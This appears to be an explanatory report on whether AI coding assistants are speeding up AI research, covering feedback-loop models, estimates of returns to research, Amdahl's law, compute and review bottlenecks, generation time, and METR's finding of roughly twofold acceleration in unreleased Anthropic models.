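A forecaster should apply the factor only to growth that doesn't already include feedback. The threefold estimate dates from before coding agents, so it probably includes little feedback. A growth rate measured in 2026 includes that year's feedback, so the forecaster needs to add only later increases. For example, if $G$ rises from 0.14 to 0.28, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency increases by a factor of $0.86/0.72$, or about 1.2.

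The same arithmetic implies stronger feedback with the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported later in 2026. Going from 4x to 12x would put $G$ above 1 if the newer model scored less than about 7 ECI points above Mythos Preview, or less than 2.4 points with human labour at a third of research effort. METR considered the 12x answers very weak evidence, so they can't establish that $G$ is above 1. But they do suggest that the 4x poll may already be too old to use for estimating how strong the feedback is now.

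### Other estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research for five kinds of software. For each kind, the last column of the table shows what the threshold would be if AI research had the same return, with the elasticity still at 6.5. This column is not from their paper.

| Software | Return to research | 90% range | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
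| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 19% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.1 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 | 10% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | 4% |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true. The range for chess follows from the standard error in the paper.)

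At the central estimates, the 9% gain per point exceeds the threshold only for SAT solvers. At the top of the range for computer vision, the threshold would be about 6%, so 9% would exceed it too.

Chess has the best data. Volunteers test proposed changes to Stockfish by letting versions play each other, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day to measure research effort. They had 255 measurements of the engine's strength. For each of the other four fields, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of authors who published on the subject. They combined this with broad starting assumptions, which makes the results tentative.

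Counting authors also leaves out computing power. If computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, total research effort did too, and the return is lower than the estimate in the table. Leaving out academics or researchers in neighbouring fields can make the estimate too low, if their numbers grew more slowly than the number of authors counted.

Dividing one growth rate by another can also give the wrong return. In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which would give a return of 2.4. A fit to the whole history gives 0.83, about a third of that. Division is valid only when growth is steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. The return of 1 in the calibration for AI also comes from division. If it were wrong by a factor of three, the threshold could be anywhere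 from 5% to 46% per ECI point.

Jones's equation may itself be the wrong description. When Erdil and colleagues applied it to the productivity of the US economy from 1948 to 2014, they found no statistically significant effect from their measure of research effort ($p = 0.13$). The chess data did show a significant effect ($p = 0.004$), but people may have run more tests when the project looked promising, which would make effort partly a result of progress.

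Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They read both this report and the work of Erdil and colleagues as finding that better algorithms do not make further improvements easy enough to find for progress to accelerate with fixed research effort. For chess, $\beta$ is about 0.48, so a doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 28% if research effort stays the same. Any acceleration would have to come from the assistants' help.

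*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The strength of the feedback, $G$, then equals the return to research, which is why a return of 1 often appears as the dividing line in the debate. If AI labour makes up only a third of research effort, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, $G$ is a third of the return. At the central estimates, $G$ would then stay above 1 only for SAT solvers.

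Forethought's later *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. Trammell argues that, in his model, a historical return below 1 rules out an explosion from this loop, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one, because a company also has to find ways to divide research among ever more AI researchers.

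### Feedback between fields and through money

Several feedback loops can together make growth accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for this, for any number of fields that contribute to each other's research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* "Explosive" means that the growth rate keeps rising.

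Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to two kinds of algorithm, those that make training more efficient and those that make finished models cheaper to run. In an invented example, a 1% improvement in either kind speeds up further discoveries of the same kind by 0.8% and of the other kind by 0.3%. If only one kind improves, each 1% of progress speeds up its own discoveries by 0.8%, so its growth fades. If both improve by 1%, discoveries of each kind speed up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. For unequal numbers and more fields, mathematicians arrange the elasticities in a table called a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example. Growth is explosive if this value is above 1.

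The economists suspect that the feedback loop from making AI cheaper to run is currently weak, because METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun soon gained little from further spending.

Revenue from better models can create another feedback loop by paying for more chips. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if such economic feedback and the feedback between fields of research together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When they fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the model stops being usable at that point.

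A rough calculation with the formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how much revenue could strengthen the feedback. In the last row of the earlier table, $G$ is 0.19. If a company with that value spends extra revenue on computing power in the same proportion as before, the combined feedback reaches 1 when each ECI point raises revenue by about 7.5%. The economists cite revenue growth of around threefold a year at AI companies, which is about 6.5% per point if ECI scores rise by 17 points a year, as the calibration implies.

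This makes the economic loop look nearly strong enough, but the calculation assumes that all revenue growth comes from better models. Some of it surely comes from customers only now adopting existing models. In addition, most of the companies' budgets come from investors, who respond to expectations as well as revenue. The economists have not yet estimated this loop, and they expect it to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. Forethought nevertheless gives the hardware loops better odds than software, at about 65% for better chip designs alone and about 80% for making more chips.

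### Data that AI companies could publish

AI companies could narrow many of these ranges with figures they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like to see, prioritizing the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that come from AI.

| What companies could publish | What it would help to estimate |
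|---|---|
| Training computation for models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and so the return to research |
| Algorithmic efficiency measured at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help as much as more computation |
| Research staff, separated from engineers and by seniority | Growth in human research effort |
| Computing power for experiments and for running assistants, over time | Growth in research effort, and how much of it AI supplies |
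| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A separate check on the growth of research effort |
| Results of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at different budgets | How much AI adds to research |

The price index is necessary because computing power gets cheaper quickly and researchers don't. A company that spends twice as much may therefore have bought much more than twice the computing power.

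A company could test whether computing power limits what assistants can add by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. The economists suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose the answers are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 times as much. The combined gain is the product of the separate gains, as expected if each input has a fixed share of effort, and labour's share is about 31%. If the answers were 1.1, 1.1 and 1.8, doubling one input would help little without doubling the other, and better assistants alone would soon stop helping. Managers might be as wrong about this as programmers are about their own speedup, but nobody outside the companies currently has even the managers' estimates.

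A trial of successive models would help most with the weakest link, which is between capability and research effort. The economists ask for a randomised trial that measures how much productivity people gain from extra capability. METR's pilot already has roughly this design. It used a fixed research task, and people with Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. To use such a result, a forecaster also needs the models' ECI scores. If the scores were 8 points apart (an invented figure), the gain would be about 7% per point. $G$ would then be 0.48 if all of research sped up as much as the task did, or 0.16 if human labour is a third of research effort.

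A company could repeat the trial with its own researchers at every release, on a mix of tasks that includes choosing and running experiments. The results would show whether the gain per ECI point is rising towards the threshold, which a single comparison over 16 points can't show.

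## What weakens or delays the feedback

A company that timed its researchers at every release would know how much faster particular tasks go. To work out how much sooner the next model arrives, it would also need to know how much of the work the assistant covers and how long the rest takes.

### The share of the work that assistants cover

Amdahl's law has a general form. If a tool covers a share $p$ of the original working time and makes that share $s$ times as fast, then

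$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the first section's example, $p$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 4, which gives an overall speedup of 1.29. A new version that doubles $s$ to 8 raises this only to 1.36, because coding has already fallen from 30 days to 7.5. If the new version is also used for other work, so that $p$ rises to 0.5, the overall speedup is 1.78.

| Share of work covered ($p$) | Overall speedup if $s = 4$ | If $s = 8$ | If covered work takes no time |
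|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.11 | 2.58 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 4.71 | 10.00 |

Growth in $p$, the share of work that the tool speeds up, is the strongest reason to distrust a historical speedup estimate. This share hardly changed for compilers, but it keeps rising for AI assistants. Repeating an old trial with a new assistant on the same tasks updates the estimate of $s$, the speedup on those tasks, but not the estimate of $p$. Missing an increase in $p$ also causes a larger error when $p$ is already high. With $s$ at 8, raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 0.4 to the overall speedup, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 2.1.

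The last column shows the limit, $1/(1-p)$, which only wider coverage can raise.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast $p$ rises. It assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. How much more of the work AI can do with a longer horizon then depends on how research hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli takes that division from 96 tasks in METR's tests and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, with a plausible range of about 30% to 73%.

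This would raise the limit on speedup very quickly. If 70% of the work required people, one doubling would cut that share to 28% and another to 11%, and the limit would rise from 1.4 to 3.5 to 8.8.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rose from 110 minutes for o3 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase of 2.7 doublings should have cut the share of research work that only people can do by more than 90%. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic still put the speedup of its research at less than twofold. Either the assistants are only slightly faster than people at much of the work they can do, or METR's tasks are a poor guide to what they can do in real research. Researchers who delegate tasks as long as the time horizon also have to check the results, since the model fails half the time.

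The formula may also be too strict because it treats every kind of work as necessary in a fixed amount, whereas a team can partly make up for scarce judgement by running more experiments. Tadepalli's model allows for this. With half the work automated and unlimited AI labour, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 2, while Tadepalli's main estimate is 5.9. The 5.9 depends on how easily one kind of research work can replace another, and Tadepalli takes that value from a model of AI automation across the whole economy.

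Wider coverage also spreads the chips that run the assistants over more work. If the same chips serve twice as many kinds of task, each task gets less AI labour and $s$ falls, unless the assistants come to need less computing power. Tadepalli finds that this is probably the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of simulated cases. Acceleration sustains itself only if coverage and efficiency both improve fast enough. They did in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

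### Computing power for experiments

An assistant can propose experiments much faster than a person can, but the company still has to run them. If ideas and experiments are complements, extra ideas soon stop helping unless the company also runs more experiments, but if they are substitutes, a team with better ideas can manage with fewer experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their main model gave 2.58. Their other model, which counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the largest models, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

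Those two numbers lead to very different forecasts. Suppose labour supplies a third of research effort, and assistants multiply labour by ten while computing power stays fixed. Research effort then grows 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, 2.2-fold with an elasticity of 1, and not at all with an elasticity of 0.

The models give different results because the price of an experiment is defined differently in each. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much of it that its share of their spending rose, which is what happens when two inputs are substitutes. But the largest AI models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than pay. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do with complements.

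The data can't show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year took nine times as much computation as its final training runs. The two figures may cover different things, and a constant error in the ratio would cancel out. But if the true ratio changed over the ten years, both results could be wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

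Those who doubt that computing power for experiments will limit the feedback reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over to the largest models, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain, but the gains would continue if AI got steadily better at predicting large results from small ones. New experiments would probably resolve this sooner than further analysis of past spending. Researchers could run trials with randomly chosen budgets and test how often an improvement found in a small training run also works in a large one.

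### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Historical evidence suggests that many of the biggest improvements would have looked modest in a small run. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computation each needed to reach the same accuracy.

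Together, the tested improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and a few changes that couldn't be tested brings the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by extrapolating to the amount of computation used to train large models in 2023. If the gain is counted in doublings, 88% of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

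The feedback weakens if computing power stops growing, because some algorithmic gains depend on that growth. An algorithm that helps more at every larger scale keeps producing gains, with no new ideas, for as long as companies train bigger models, and an observer would record this as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show how much measured progress depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design, the algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

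It also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An idea that helps only in a huge training run may score badly in the quick, cheap tests that suit assistants best. A company that let its agents discard everything that failed at small scale could lose an advance as important as the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than large models have, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond what they tested. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the difference. The study also covers inventions only through 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Some improvements do carry over to larger models. The choice of optimiser made about the same difference at every scale they tested, which fits the spread of Muon from the NanoGPT speedrun to far larger models.

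### Human review

More code also requires more checking. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) within a year. The company did not limit their use of commercial AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

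The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had doubled after roughly nine months of use. A trial in the first month would have produced a speedup estimate of 1.12. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect is uncertain, but longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

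The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

In the formula, review is part of the work that the assistant doesn't speed up, and it can take longer when the assistant writes the code. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 30 days of coding, 10 of review and 60 of other work. An assistant that codes four times as fast cuts the coding to 7.5 days. If its code takes twice as long to review, the project takes 87.5 days instead of 77.5, and the overall speedup is 1.14 instead of 1.29.

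Companies can also hand the review to AI. At the company in the study, developers undid or repaired merged changes no more often than before, which suggests that automated review did no obvious harm. But those counts include only mistakes that people noticed. A silent error in a training program, like the ignored setting in the NanoGPT speedrun, could spoil many experiments before anyone found it.

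Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for review did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume. This doesn't prove that the tools fail, since people with the heaviest load may be the first to try them. Of the developers who answered a question about how their work had changed, 71% agreed that their reviews now dealt more with design and intent. We would expect this from the formula, since AI takes over the easier checks and people spend their time on what is left. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers run an AI review of their code and fix what it finds before they ask a colleague to look.

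### Code that never reaches users

Even code that passes review may have little effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A forecaster who used the 180% figure as the speedup would expect 2.8 times as many releases, but the actual increase was only to 1.3 times as many.

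Downloads matter less for the feedback from one model to the next, because a script that improves a training run is useful even if only one team uses it. Feedback through revenue does depend on customers, since programs that nobody wants don't bring in money to buy more chips.

### Data and easy gains

Better algorithms and more chips may not help if a model has too little good data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible limit, but they also include a reply from Ho, Besiroglu and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same amount of data. If so, better algorithms make up for some of the shortage, and it need not slow progress.

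That reply works best where the data already covers the subject, and less well for knowledge that people rarely write down or skills that a computer can't grade. Companies now improve models largely by letting them practise on tasks with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. An assistant can write more of these tasks for coding and mathematics, but it would find it much harder to write a reliable test of whether a research project was worth starting.

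Easy gains can run out too. AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data, or correct the balance between model size and data, only once. The exponent $\beta$ in the previous section's equation accounts for this.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), whose model Tadepalli describes briefly, instead compare research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. AI labour is abundant in their model, so discoveries are limited by how high it can reach. We would then expect a new AI model to bring a burst of discoveries, followed by a lull once the agents had picked everything within reach. METR's agents slowed down in much the same way in the NanoGPT speedrun.

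Each better model can make harder improvements, which helps offset the loss of the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many new improvements the next model can make and how much the previous ones helped to build it. Tadepalli objects that AI labour isn't abundant in practice, since running agents takes chips. An assistant may therefore be capable of an improvement that nobody can afford the chips to pursue.

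### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

Assistants could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the same assistants made slow progress at other work, such as running a building site.

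AI may plausibly improve faster at work that is easy to check. A computer can test within minutes whether a training program runs faster, while the results of a business decision may take years to appear. The economists who draw this distinction admit that it is too sharp. Rapid progress on easily checked work would probably extend to much of programming and mathematics, and might spread to other fields.

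Forecasters should therefore specify whose speedup they are predicting. If a hospital's software team spends most of its time finding out what doctors need, a speedup estimate from that team may stay roughly right for it even while AI companies speed up a great deal.

Within AI research, assistants will probably help with some parts of training much more than with others, and this can produce a spurt that soon fades. Suppose that training a model requires two computations that cost the same, and that AI helps researchers improve only one of them. The economists add up the costs, so overall efficiency $A$ depends on the efficiency of the two parts as

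$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If AI doubles $A_2$ every year while $A_1$ stays the same, and each part initially needs 50 units of computation, the total falls from 100 to 75 in the first year, 62.5 in the second and about 56 in the third. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, 20% and 11% in those years. By Amdahl's law, applied here to computation, it can never more than double, because the first part still needs 50 units.

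Someone who measured progress in the first year could easily mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration. Unlike the other snapshot estimates in this report, theirs would be too high for later years.

A spurt also ends when the part that AI is improving approaches a natural limit. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve.

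Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, for example in making finished models run more efficiently, and least in designing new types of network. This would weaken the feedback, because the switch from LSTMs to a new type of network, transformers, accounts for 72% of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, counted in doublings. Progress can still pick up again if the next assistant can help with the part that the last one couldn't, because $p$ then rises.

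### How long one trip around the loop takes

Each trip around the feedback loop takes time, because a company has to do the research, train the new model, test it and get its staff to use it. The previous section's equations leave out this delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls it the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics, and thinks most models of the feedback neglect it.

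If each trip takes a time $T$ and multiplies capability by a factor $m$, capability doubles every

$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 m}$$

Two hypothetical companies each make every new model 1.5 times as capable as their last, on some suitable scale. One takes 12 months per generation and the other takes 4.

| | 12-month generations | 4-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 20.5 months | 6.8 months |
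| Capability after one year | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| After two years | 2.3x | 11.4x |
| After three years | 3.4x | 38x |

Each model contributes as much to the next at one company as at the other, so the companies progress at different speeds only because the time between models differs. A forecaster who knows only how much better each model is than the last can't tell how fast progress will be.

A company can release models often and still have a long feedback loop. The slower company could publish an intermediate model every four months, each 1.14 times as capable as the one before, and capability would still grow only 1.5-fold a year. Its assistants would improve a little earlier, but it would have made no more progress by the end of the year.

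Coding assistants shorten a model generation only by speeding up the stages they help with. If a 12-month generation consists of six months of research, four of training and two of testing, an assistant that makes the research three times as fast cuts the generation to eight months. Even if the research took no time, the generation would still take six months. Staff also need time to learn to use the assistants. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers took about nine months to double their output, and Anthropic released three major models during the study.

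Ord uses the generation time to question one of the more dramatic predictions about AI. Many economic models of the feedback use continuous equations. If growth in these models is faster than exponential, they usually have a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. For example, let capability $A$ start at 1 and grow at a rate of $A^2$ per year. The solution is

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

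which is infinite after exactly one year.

Suppose the same improvement instead arrives in steps, with each trip around the loop taking a year and adding $A^2$. Capability goes from 1 to 2 after one year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years. This is still much faster than exponential growth, and progress can speed up without limit. But a loop of fixed length can't produce a singularity, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

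A singularity requires trips around the feedback loop to get shorter quickly. If they take a year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per trip would be enough. Ord considers this very unlikely in practice, because most loops have a minimum length. A new method of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way to train a model takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a model better, so the gains from that loop would soon run out.

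The feedback can matter even if capability never becomes infinite. If the generation time falls from 12 months to 4 and can't fall any further, while each model remains 1.5 times as capable as the last, growth speeds up as the generations get shorter, then settles at the steady rate in the table's last column. A forecast that assumed the growth rate would keep rising because it had risen for two years would be far too high. Ord adds that a faster steady rate could still be dangerous. If AI research went ten times as fast, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

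Safety problems lengthened the feedback loop in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A single two-week pause delays every later model by about two weeks but doesn't change the growth rate. If every four-month generation needed two extra weeks for safety work, the faster company's growth would fall from 3.4-fold to about threefold a year.

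## Whether the feedback shows in the pace of AI progress

If AI assistants speed up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. Outsiders can check this against test scores, which are more reliable than people's estimates of their own productivity. The scores of released models have risen at a nearly steady pace since 2024. In November 2026, however, METR reported that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before.

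### What each view predicts

The equations for feedback strength can be turned into forecasts of the ECI. Suppose that without an assistant, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computation grows 4.5-fold. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the ECI then rises by 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 16.9 points a year. The table shows how an assistant would change that pace. (The economists' paper doesn't contain these figures.)

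| Effect of the assistant | ECI points in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Doubles research effort once | 20.2 | 17.7 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Multiplies research effort by a further 1.5 each year, thanks to more chips | 18.0 | 19.2 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Improves through its own help, with a feedback strength of 0.56 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

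A fast first year is little evidence of feedback, because the one-time gain produces the fastest first year in the table. The cases become easy to tell apart only in the second and third years. With a feedback strength of 1, the ECI would rise by 23 points in the first year and 49 in the second, and the pace would keep climbing. A real company would see these differences later, because the equations leave out the generation time.

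In the third row, the assistant improves every year but the pace levels off, so a steady trend is compatible with improving assistants.

### The public record since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this faster trend began just when people were saying that training larger models had stopped producing gains. Coding agents can't have started the acceleration, because Claude Code came out only in February 2025.

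The pace has changed little since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Meanwhile, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80%. If feedback of 0.56 had begun when coding agents arrived, the table suggests the pace should have risen by about six points by the second year, which would be hard to miss. Weak feedback could easily go unnoticed, since it might add only a point a year.

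Time horizons have also grown faster. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven. But the company's own examples don't show the pace still rising. The time horizon doubled 4.5 times in the year from Claude Opus 3 (four minutes) to Claude Sonnet 3.7 (about an hour and a half), but only 3 times in the following year, to Claude Opus 4.6 (twelve hours). Each measurement could be off by a factor of two, so this slowdown may not be real.

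METR's current tasks can no longer settle whether feedback from coding agents is speeding up AI progress, even though that feedback should now be getting easier to see. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and called this the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks.

Requiring a higher success rate gives shorter time horizons, which METR can still measure. Shortly after Mythos Preview came out, Todd predicted from Anthropic's benchmark scores that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about six hours. That would have been six months of progress in two months, and he called it a key figure to watch. METR's estimate was three hours, according to the futurist Ramez Naam in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. This was half of Todd's prediction, but still about three times the figure for Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier.

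Todd considered several explanations for Mythos Preview's jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Anthropic could have used far more training computation than usual, which would bring later progress forward without changing the trend. The model cost about five times as much to use, so it may be about five times larger. Models could also have picked up general skills that help with tasks of any length. Finally, AI assistants could have sped up Anthropic's research about threefold.

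Todd found the first two most plausible. He relied on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, well below the 4x they reported. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Revenue seems to show a clearer acceleration, but total revenue can accelerate even when no company does, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share was rising. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another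 starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### Naam's argument and two replies

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in September 2026 he argued that this help had not produced the further acceleration that a runaway feedback loop requires. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress quickly compared with almost any other technology.

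If self-sustaining acceleration requires a feedback strength of 1, Naam's estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Algorithms would then improve 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as they would without feedback. Because algorithms supply about 42% of the growth in effective computation, the ECI would rise only 5% to 10% faster, or about one extra point a year. The steady public trend is consistent with this small effect, but it is about equally consistent with no feedback.

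His most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how often its models completed research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon, measured as the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points double the time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol's would be about four hours, 16 times as long.

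Naam concedes that these are different kinds of task. The flat result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could improve a good deal while its success rate stayed the same. Researchers tend to give a better model harder work, and tasks that would each take a person 15 minutes can differ greatly in difficulty. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged the results.

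One reply to Naam is that AI tools do help, but research is getting harder, which offsets the gain. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the premise. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, probably because ideas are getting harder to find.

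This can explain how assistants became much more useful while the pace stayed flat. But in Jones's equation, difficulty normally rises with progress, and growth in staff and computing power was already making up for that. If assistants added to this growth, the pace should have risen somewhat, as in the third row of the table. For it to stay completely flat, the difficulty of finding ideas must have risen faster than before, or other research inputs must have grown more slowly. Even then, the reply implies that progress would have slowed without the assistants, which is no reason to expect it to speed up from now on.

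Another reply is that each new point of capability may now help research more than earlier points did. Cunningham and colleagues think so, and therefore don't treat their average of 9% per point as a limit on future gains. Naam's reading of the past could still be correct under this reply, but it might not hold in the future. The economists also cite a forecasting study from August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

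### What METR found in unreleased models

Naam also relied on public scores, which lag behind the research. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it, so public scores in September reflect work from the spring or earlier. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

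Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the released models alone can still support an argument for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. When METR included unreleased models, it estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the earlier rate, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

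These scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Todd guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would give Anthropic's version more weight, because coding by agents is what could start a feedback loop. But Mythos Preview looked far ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's. A company that starts behind its competitors can also double its pace of improvement without the industry's best models improving any faster.

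METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. This weakens Todd's second explanation, though a single unusually large training run could still explain part of the jump at Mythos Preview. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

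METR and Anthropic may disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer models.

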